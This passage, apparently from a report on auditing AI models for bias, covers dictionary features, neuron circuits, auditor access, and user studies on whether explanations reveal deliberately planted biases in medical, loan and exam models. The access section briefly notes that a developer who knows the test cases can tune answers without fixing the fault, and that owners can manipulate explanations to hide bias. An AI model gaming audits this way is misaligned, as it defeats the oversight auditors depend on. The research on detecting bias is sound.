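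The labels can also be wrong. In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's examples, the automatic label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature activated mainly on informal French. Their program tests each label on new examples and revises it up to four times. A revised label came out best for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model that wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence for revising labels than it looks, because if the original label and its four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would come out best 80% of the time by chance.

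Other problems make proxies harder to detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every district 7 resident in the bank's data belonged to group A, a single dictionary entry might stand for both. The paper also discusses larger dictionaries that split a feature into narrower ones, or let a specific feature take over part of a broader one's activity. A reviewer who watched only a feature labelled "women" could then miss cases in which a feature labelled "nurses" carried the same information.

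A new model normally needs a new dictionary and new labels. To avoid this, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on four models and then fit it to a fifth. The shared features left between 31% and 53% of the variation in the original models' activations unexplained, and 59% and 73% for the two models added later. A dictionary, like extracted rules, therefore represents the model imperfectly. Wu and Che train a second dictionary on the unexplained variation to look for unusual behaviour, but its features need their own labels.

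### Circuits

A dictionary lists what a model represents, but not how the parts work together. A circuit is a small set of internal parts, and the connections between them, that produces one behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion weights.

One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the strength of this preference. To test a proposed circuit, the researchers replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average, then calculated

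$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no units})}$$

where "no units" means that every unit has its average value. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with no units and 3.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains all the parts that matter, the preference should then disappear.

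Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary units, or neurons, can be as small as circuits of dictionary features. Many researchers had thought neuron circuits would be too large to study, which was a major reason for building dictionaries. Arora and colleagues measured neurons at an earlier step of the calculation than previous work had, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and used a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 460,000, were enough for near-perfect results on verb agreement. Neuron circuits also avoid a dictionary's reconstruction errors, because neurons are parts of the model itself.

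The connections are harder to reduce in number. The researchers needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of just over 80% on the same task.

They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons above a cut-off they had chosen. They used automatic descriptions of these neurons to pick 23 with especially clear meanings, then sorted those into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. A reviewer could use the same approach to check whether a hiring model's answer depends on neurons that respond to an applicant's sex.

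These numbers can be set beside those for XCON, the program that configured computers.

| System | Entries in total | Entries involved in one case |
|---|---|---|
| XCON in 1980 | 666 rules | 847 rule applications per order, on average |
| One dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 or 65,000 features | About 80 or 160 per token |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | About 460,000 | 257 for the question about Dallas |

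A circuit for one answer has fewer parts than an XCON run, and software can rank its neurons by contribution so a reader can start with the most important. But an XCON rule specifies exactly when it applies and what it does, while a neuron's description is a guess based on examples. The 257 neurons also explain only one answer to one short question, and Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A ranked list of a few hundred parts may well be easier to work with than thousands of rules when someone already suspects a particular bias. But if they want to know whether the model has any bias at all, the dictionaries and circuits are at least as hard to survey as a large rule base, and their labels are less reliable.

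### How much access reviewers need

With *black-box* access, an outsider can submit cases and record the answers. This is enough to estimate Shapley values and extract rules, and also to compare outputs by group if the outsider knows who belongs to which group. Concept tests, dictionaries and circuits require *white-box* access, which means access to the activations and often the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box* access for the training data, documentation, internal test results and details of how an organisation uses the system.

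"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need to do more than query a model and read its outputs. A model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the findings depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the test cases can change the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't tell whether an acceptable answer came from the model or from a filter that screens its output. If they find a problem, queries give them little information about its cause.

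The main objection to deep access is that it could expose valuable weights and training methods to leaks, theft or sabotage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges this risk, although it also favours deep access. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can work on the company's premises, or run their analyses on its computers through an interface that never releases the weights. They concede that making such an interface both flexible and secure is still a research problem. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules.

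The risk of giving auditors access also depends on the type of information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers information about a company's structure the clearest case for unrestricted access, since sharing it risks little more than embarrassment. Technical information carries the highest security risk, but without it auditors cannot offer any assurance about the model itself.

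*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it carries fewer risks and provides evidence about the actual system. Such access also works the same way whatever is inside, so an auditor could apply the same test to a rule set and a neural network. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more secretive, which is a practical reason to develop black-box methods.

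In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much access to a classifier's internals helps an auditor. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with varying gaps between two groups' average predictions. They then trained other networks to estimate each gap, varying the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the classifier's internals it received. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than deeper access did. Access to the internals was decisive in a separate task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input.

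The result for group gaps is unsurprising, because such a gap is defined by the outputs. If the bank refuses 40% of group A and 20% of group B, the standard error of the 20-point difference is about 9 points with 50 applicants from each group and about 0.9 with 5,000 from each. Testing more applicants improves the estimate more than looking inside the network does. But the experiment doesn't show that access is unimportant for finding proxies or shortcuts, and its classifiers had only five inputs.

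Using deep access also takes a lot of computing power. He and colleagues needed 14 specialised processors to train their dictionaries, and for their largest model they had covered only some of the layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate, with auditors accepting less access in exchange for more queries or computing power where the task allows it.

Some AI companies have started giving outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues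 that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. Both companies acted voluntarily, and their arrangements don't cover the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions about people.

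## Experiments that test whether people notice a deliberately biased model

The methods in the previous section produce heat maps, scores and lists of concepts, but people still have to recognise a model's bias from them. Whether they can is hard to study with models in everyday use, because nobody knows for certain which biases those models have. Researchers therefore build a model with a known bias and see whether people notice it.

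Researchers first plant a bias in a model. For example, they might add a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of young children, so that the model learns to rely on the tag. After checking that it does, they show people its decisions, usually with explanations for only some participants. They then measure whether people report the bias, trust the model less or avoid its mistakes. Many of the planted biases are shortcuts, but the loan and exam models described below also treat groups differently.

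### Clinicians and a model that recognised age

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians when a model is biased.

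The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

Eight of the nine cases are relevant here. Clinicians assessed two without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They assessed three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that most influenced each prediction.

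One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, rather than the lungs.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
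|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered accuracy more than the standard models raised it. At these rates, AI without heat maps would lower overall accuracy if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased.

Clinicians with heat maps lost 2.3 points less with the biased models, but the confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference may be due to chance. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have offset less than two-thirds of the loss.

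To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to notice that the bright areas were bones, guess that the model was responding to bone density, and connect bone density with age. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which is not many to spot a pattern from. The trial measured clinicians' diagnoses, not whether they became suspicious of the model, so some may have found a heat map odd and still let the model's score influence them.

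Heat maps may add little even when nobody has planted a bias. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

### Shortcuts in images

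A classic example of a biased model is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies based on whether the picture contains snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) covers a large study that included a husky and wolf task, in which people used heat maps to learn how the classifier behaved. The heat maps were enough to identify bias in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

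Fel suggests that this may be because heat maps show which part of an image a model uses, but not which features of that part. For the wolves, the location is nearly enough, since a heat map that is bright over the background and dark over the animal suggests that the model relies on the background. But a highlighted bone in an X-ray could mean that the model is using the bone's density, shape or position.

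People who know the wolf example already know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated what happens when people lack that knowledge, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three shortcuts in models that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog breeds: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background.

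To confirm that a model used a shortcut, they took images without it that the model had not assigned to the class linked to the shortcut, class $j$. They then added the shortcut and measured how often the model switched to that class:

$$\text{reliance} = P\big(f(x \text{ with shortcut}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 such images into class $j$, reliance is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model biased if its reliance was above 0.85, and normal if its reliance was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

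When reviewers knew which shortcut to test for, they could detect the tag and stripe shortcuts with either heat maps or the concept test TCAV, but neither worked well for the blur. A reviewer who did not know the shortcut might examine only images that lacked it, or test only medical concepts. In that case, the methods could not reliably separate biased models from normal ones.

Heat maps also produced false alarms. For dog pictures with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Four heat-map methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for models that ignored it. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it.

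Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, warning |
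|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other combinations were ineffective. But among people with concept scores, the warning also lowered the median rating of the normal model by one point. The warning may have made them more suspicious of every model without helping them tell the biased model from the normal one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did.

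*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score how well different types of explanation reveal them. Such a score can show that an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, but people may still overlook that evidence.

### Six displays of a biased loan model

An explanation of a loan decision can list the inputs by name, so readers don't have to guess what a highlighted area means. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied how the design of such explanations affects what people notice. Their 818 participants, mostly not experts in machine learning, saw a model that recommended loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was much more likely to approve men. Participants examined seven scenarios,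 including one in which a man and a woman who were otherwise identical got different decisions.

The first part of the study compared six displays. Participants received a comprehension score based on their answers to questions about the model's decision and the inputs behind it. They also judged whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, used the right inputs and was fair, and rated their trust in it.

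| Display | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for each input's weight, with a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Contributions as arrows that add up to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
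| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of how the prediction changes when one input changes | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. This seems to be because they saw more bias in it, since comprehension no longer had a significant effect on trust once the researchers accounted for perceived bias.

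The if-then rules had the lowest comprehension score, even though rules are supposed to be easy to read. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because two of the three comprehension questions asked about the influence of individual inputs, which the other displays were better suited to show. More surprisingly, people who used the ceteris-paribus profiles perceived the least bias, even though these profiles include direct evidence of discrimination, a chart of what would happen if only the applicant's sex changed. Readers had to work out the size of the effect from the chart, whereas the four displays with high comprehension scores showed it explicitly.

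Three further experiments tested cause and effect. Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles considerably improved comprehension, but people perceived slightly more bias and trusted the model slightly less. In another experiment, participants who saw a model that approved men and women at similar rates perceived less bias and trusted it more. In the last experiment, which kept the biased model, a more complicated display made people perceive less bias and trust the model more, although their comprehension hardly changed.

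These effects on perceived bias were small, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have become suspicious simply because they saw sex listed as an input. Some people considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex or age. A proxy such as postal district would not raise the same suspicion. People's own interests also affected their judgement, since they perceived much less bias when they expected the model to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them.

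### When more information hid a single rule

Naming a model's inputs does not help much if readers can't tell which ones it uses. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. This is a single if-then rule, but none of the 83 participants noticed it.

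All participants saw the same eight candidates' profiles, the model's prediction for each, and a note on who had developed it. One group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. Another saw these statistics, charts of each candidate's scores, and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but it did not help people judge whether the model was fair. For example, the model's accuracy was 93.7%, but predicting success for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

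Participants with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than those with the least information did. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned problems with race or gender, and fewer people did so in the groups that saw more. Nobody correctly described how the model worked.

The experiment did not test how people would react to seeing the rule itself. Most would probably have objected at once, which is the best case for readable models. But the rule was short and mentioned race and sex directly, so this inference doesn't extend to a proxy spread over hundreds of rules.

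A model's owner can manipulate its explanations to hide bias, so a reassuring explanation from the owner is weak evidence that the model is fair.

### Telling people how biased the model is

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct display of bias, which included a line showing how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and bars showing how much each input contributed to that bias. They asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole to candidates with realistic criminal records. Participants made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with both recommendations and the bias display. The researchers generated the recommendations and displays artificially so that they could balance them across groups.

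Each participant's parole denial rates for black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with recommendations and 14 with the bias display. Accuracy stayed at about 60%. Daish and colleagues conclude that the display made decisions fairer than people's unaided judgement.

The different numbers of decisions in each condition could also explain these figures. Each person assessed four candidates from each ethnic group when working alone, eight with recommendations and 16 with the display, and smaller samples tend to produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points in the three conditions, which is almost exactly what the study found. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect from the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand. Even so,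 the gaps in denial rates are not convincing evidence that the display made anyone fairer. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would be a better test.

### Models that predict named concepts first

A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network that has to pass its reasoning through a list of named concepts. The first part of the network, $g$, estimates from the input $x$ how strongly each concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part, $h$, predicts the answer from those estimates alone:

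$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = h(\hat{c})$$

A hypothetical version of the biased pneumonia model might estimate "cloudy area in the lung" at 0.1 and "low bone density" at 0.9, then predict pneumonia. A clinician could read "low bone density" without interpreting a heat map. The clinician could also set that estimate to 0, which researchers call an *intervention*, and see whether the prediction changes.

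Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 dermatology specialists and trainees and 104 lay people. Each dermatologist diagnosed ten images with help from a model that used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model diagnosed 70% of these images correctly. All the dermatologists could change the concepts with sliders, and seven did.

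The dermatologists agreed with the model's first answer 82% of the time when they did not use the sliders on an image, which was more than its accuracy justified. When they used the sliders, they initially agreed 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that interventions help people trust a model to the right degree. But the dermatologists chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them mainly when they already doubted the answer. Overall accuracy was similar for those who intervened (78.6%) and those who did not (78.0%).

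The lay participants played blackjack with a model that read the cards, estimated concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and suggested a move. Some had a model that chose the best move 99% of the time on test cards, while others had one that did so only 81% of the time because the researchers had trained it on a different design of aces and sevens. Among people without sliders, seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 85% to 91% with the accurate model and from 78% to 81% with the inaccurate one. Sliders made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their play, and Furby and colleagues warn that sliders can lead people to trust the model too much.

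People who used the sliders kept correcting the concepts the model got wrong, but made fewer changes over time to those it got right. This suggests that naming concepts helps people notice when a model has misread its input. The test was easy, though, since anyone can add up a hand of cards. Also, neither experiment planted a bias against a group.

The dermatologists' changes often made the list of concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis, apparently because the model weighed the concepts differently than the dermatologists did. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Bias in how the model weighs the concepts would not appear in the list, so someone would have to move the sliders to find it.

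A shortcut can also affect the first part, for example if the model judges "cloudy area in the lung" partly from bone density. Models designed around concepts still learn shortcuts, according to *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025). In its user study, people look at the image patches behind each concept and mark any concept whose patches show the wrong object. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022), in which people chose concepts to remove from a model whose training data had misleading correlations. Removing the concepts they chose worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as further training.

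These tasks tell people to look for irrelevant concepts and show each concept separately. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) used a harder task. Its 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI explained each decision by showing five other pictures, without labels, that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant.

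A training video had told participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail in new situations. They still gave it nearly the same average rating when the backgrounds matched (55.0 out of 100) as when they varied (53.6). Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 clearly preferred matching ones. Participants did care about relevant features, since they rated the AI 12 points higher when the pictures consistently showed people at the same distance from the tracks. However, they were rating how well the AI did its job, and might have been more critical if the researchers had asked them to look for bias.

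### When explanations help people find bias

Explanations seem to work best when they name the feature and show its effect on the decision, which makes these results less contradictory than they first appear. The clinicians had to infer from a highlighted bone that a model was using age, and the railway participants had to identify a background shared by five pictures. In the loan study, the word "sex" appeared beside a number showing its influence, and people perceived more bias when that influence was explicit. The explanations in the exam study also named race and gender, but they listed them among other details and didn't show how much each one counted.

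Knowing what to look for also helps. The clearest evidence comes from Adebayo and colleagues' tests of the methods themselves. Their experiment with people provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A warning also made a difference when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a readable pricing formula.

But once people know which feature to suspect, they often don't need an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their models relied on a tag by adding it to images and watching the answers change. A patient's age is hard to change in an X-ray, but a hospital could compare the model's scores for patients over and under 80 who did not have pneumonia. A large difference would show that something was wrong, and a named concept such as bone density could then help explain why.

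## Expert panels that examine what an image model has learned

A hospital can test whether bone density explains a model's errors only if someone first thinks of bone density. Finding such factors is harder with images than with loan applications, because an image has pixels instead of named columns, and a neural network may respond to patterns that nobody has listed. This was less of a problem with older medical software. The developers of the M1000 ImageChecker, which US regulators approved in 1998 for screening mammograms, programmed it to detect two patterns: clusters of at least three bright spots, and groups of lines radiating from one point. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, contrasts such programs with neural networks, which may not follow any expert's reasoning.

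Researchers can uncover some of these patterns by altering an image until the network's answer changes, then asking specialists what is different.

### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this method to five programs that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from benign look-alikes. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD). Two were academic models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and the fifth was a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition. They later published a journal version of the audit, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

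For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models (software that produces new images) to make two altered copies of a real photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. These copies are called counterfactual images. A reviewer who changes the postal district on a loan application decides what to change, but here the software determines the changes. It may make several at once, and the experts have to work out what they are.

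Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible flaws. This left 192 source photographs: 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 taken with ordinary cameras. With five classifiers, that made 960 pairs.

The dermatologists then worked separately. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They did not know which classifier was involved or which copy it had rated malignant. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of terms for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new ones. Since 20 pairs took about half an hour, the full set would have taken each dermatologist around 24 hours.

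Finally, the researchers counted the descriptions. For each classifier and feature, they calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of times a dermatologist noted the feature}}{\text{number of pairs} \times \text{number of dermatologists}}$$

They did this separately for features that were stronger in the malignant copy and for those stronger in the benign copy. A feature had a clear direction only if one count was more than twice the other. For example, if the lesion was darker in 50 malignant copies and 20 benign ones, darkness would point towards melanoma, but with counts of 50 and 30 it would have no clear direction.

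### Sound and doubtful features

The audit found a mixture of features that dermatologists use and features that they don't.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers' ratings | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermatoscope images | Recognised sign |
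| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant for some, especially the competition model | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes more malignant on ordinary photographs | May hint at the part of the body |
| Grooves in surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May hint at age or the part of the body |
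| Pinker image | Varied | Probably a result of lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant on ordinary photographs | May reflect skin tone, lighting or both |

Darker lesions were the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's developers had not trained it on dermatoscope images, which may explain why it was the exception.

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs. It was most prominent for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The generative model can't separate skin tone from shadow or exposure, so the audit doesn't establish that any classifier responds to skin tone itself. Even sensitivity to lighting could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune their products for light skin. Earlier research had found that such classifiers perform worse on dark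 skin, and the audit suggests how this might happen. The dermatologists reported the feature without being told to look for it, whereas the reviewers in Adebayo and colleagues' tests needed to know which shortcut to suspect.

A heat map that highlighted the surrounding skin could not have distinguished between hair, grooves, brown spots and colour, because they all occupy the same area. Nor could it have located a pink tint that covers the whole image. The dermatologists could name these differences and compare them with the signs that doctors use. DeGrave considered testing for concept directions inside the networks instead, but doubted that a single direction represents each concept well.

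DeGrave and colleagues then tested the pink tint on real photographs by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images. Pinker images made DeepDerm's ratings more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. This is the audit's strongest evidence because it does not depend on the generative model or the dermatologists' visual judgment.

The test also shows that the counts do not rank features by importance. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for the competition model, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm. A feature's count depends partly on how easy it is to see. The researchers did not run this test on hair, grooves or darker skin because they could not reliably add or remove most of the other features without changing something else.

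The classifier whose results best match experts' judgments is not necessarily the most accurate. Scanoma's results were closest to the dermatologists' judgments about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma.

### Making and checking the altered images

The dermatology audit trained each generative model to minimise three penalties:

$$\text{total} = \text{unrealistic appearance} + \text{wrong rating} + 3 \times \text{failure to recover the original}$$

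The last term requires that a second pass through the model turn the altered image back into roughly the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier version of the method gave this term a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight until they could see the alterations, so their judgement helped determine how much the dermatologists saw.

They also changed which real images were used to judge whether an altered image looked realistic. The earlier version compared each altered image only with real images that the classifier had rated similarly. If photographs of melanoma often included a ruler, the model might have added one even if the classifier ignored rulers. The new version compared altered images with all real images, which removed the incentive to add such features.

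Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a newer technique on photographs of the retina. Their classifiers detected diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The technique uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. To make a photograph of a healthy retina show signs of disease, the software adds noise to it and then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the diffusion model keeps the image realistic, the classifier pushes it towards "diseased", and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

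An ordinary classifier often had too weak an effect on the image to produce visible disease. The researchers therefore combined it with a second classifier trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. This produced clearer lesions, but both classifiers would then shape the image an auditor saw, even though only one was under examination.

To test realism, the researchers showed sets of three images, two real photographs and one altered one, to six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, who had up to 20 seconds to view each set. They identified the altered image 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. For images altered with an older technique, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time.

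Five ophthalmologists also judged whether 20 real and 20 altered photographs showed disease that needed a referral. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the altered ones, which suggests that the added and removed lesions made medical sense. However, the researchers had chosen altered images that most participants in the first test had mistaken for real ones, so this result applies to the technique's most convincing images.

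The technique was less convincing on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Ophthalmologists spotted the altered scan in two-thirds of the sets that showed healthy eyes. The software had filled in the cavities that disease leaves but had not restored the retina's normal thickness.

Experts may also improve with practice. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, cardiologists did no better than guessing at identifying generated heart images, but their average score rose by about 20% the second time. None of the nine knew about the technology beforehand.

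For an audit, the software's omissions are the more serious problem. When Ilanchezian and colleagues asked it for severe retinopathy, they usually got a few scattered haemorrhages, without the heavy bleeding or laser scars common in real cases. Their training data contained few such cases. If a feature never appears in the altered images, either the classifier doesn't use it or the generative model can't produce it, and an auditor can't tell which from the images alone. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using their technique to check classifiers for shortcuts such as hospital logos, but they did not try this.

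### Bias, confounding or a new finding

After experts name an unexpected feature, they still have to decide what it means. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) set up a panel to do this in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. The panel examined classifiers for eight tasks, including detecting cataracts from photographs of the eye and predicting race from chest X-rays. It included machine learning engineers, epidemiologists, a specialist in how people use computers, and either a radiologist or two ophthalmologists, depending on the images.

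Their generative model, StylEx, alters one feature at a time. It represents each image with thousands of settings. The software turned each setting up and down across 1,000 images and kept the settings that often changed the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. For most tasks, it also measured whether the same change affected predictions of the patient's age or sex.

The panel then followed a fixed procedure:

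1. Everyone saw five animated examples of a feature growing stronger and weaker, with the classifier's changing predictions.
2. The clinicians described what was changing in the body or the image.
3. The social scientists read the clinicians' notes and added their own, using prompts about society, neighbourhoods, hospitals and individual patients.
4. Each member reviewed all the notes alone and searched the research in their own field.
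5. The panel met to discuss possible explanations. It did not force a consensus, and recorded alternatives when several were plausible.
6. It listed studies or checks that could test the explanations.

The panel judged each feature without a fixed formula. If medical research already linked the feature to the condition, the panel treated it as a known sign. If the feature could have come from who was in the data or how staff took the images, the panel suspected bias or confounding, in which a third factor makes two otherwise unrelated things appear together. If the feature was new but medically plausible, the panel treated it as a hypothesis for further research.

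For example, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The engineers called the feature "eye makeup". The medical expert pointed out that women wear more eye makeup and tend to have lower haemoglobin, and the software showed that eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel concluded that sex was probably a confounder and that developers should correct this before considering using the model. The social scientists added that the effect might differ for people with darker skin or other colours of eyeliner.

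Paler eyelid edges raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes. The panel thought the paleness might be a subtle sign of disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. The link could be a discovery, but environmental irritants or makeup could also explain it.

The mixture of specialists mattered most for race. More visible bones raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black. A research scientist wondered about posture, and the medical expert suggested bone density. A radiologist working alone might have stopped there, but the social scientists noted that nutrition and environment can affect bone density, and the panel declined to conclude that the difference was biological.

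### Explanations that fit too easily

Experts can usually think of a reason for a pattern, whether or not the reason is true. The clearest example in Lang and colleagues' study was a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. The medical experts first saw this feature without knowing whether it raised or lowered the predicted probability of poor diabetes control. They reasoned that older patients have the ring and also tend to have worse control, but a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability.

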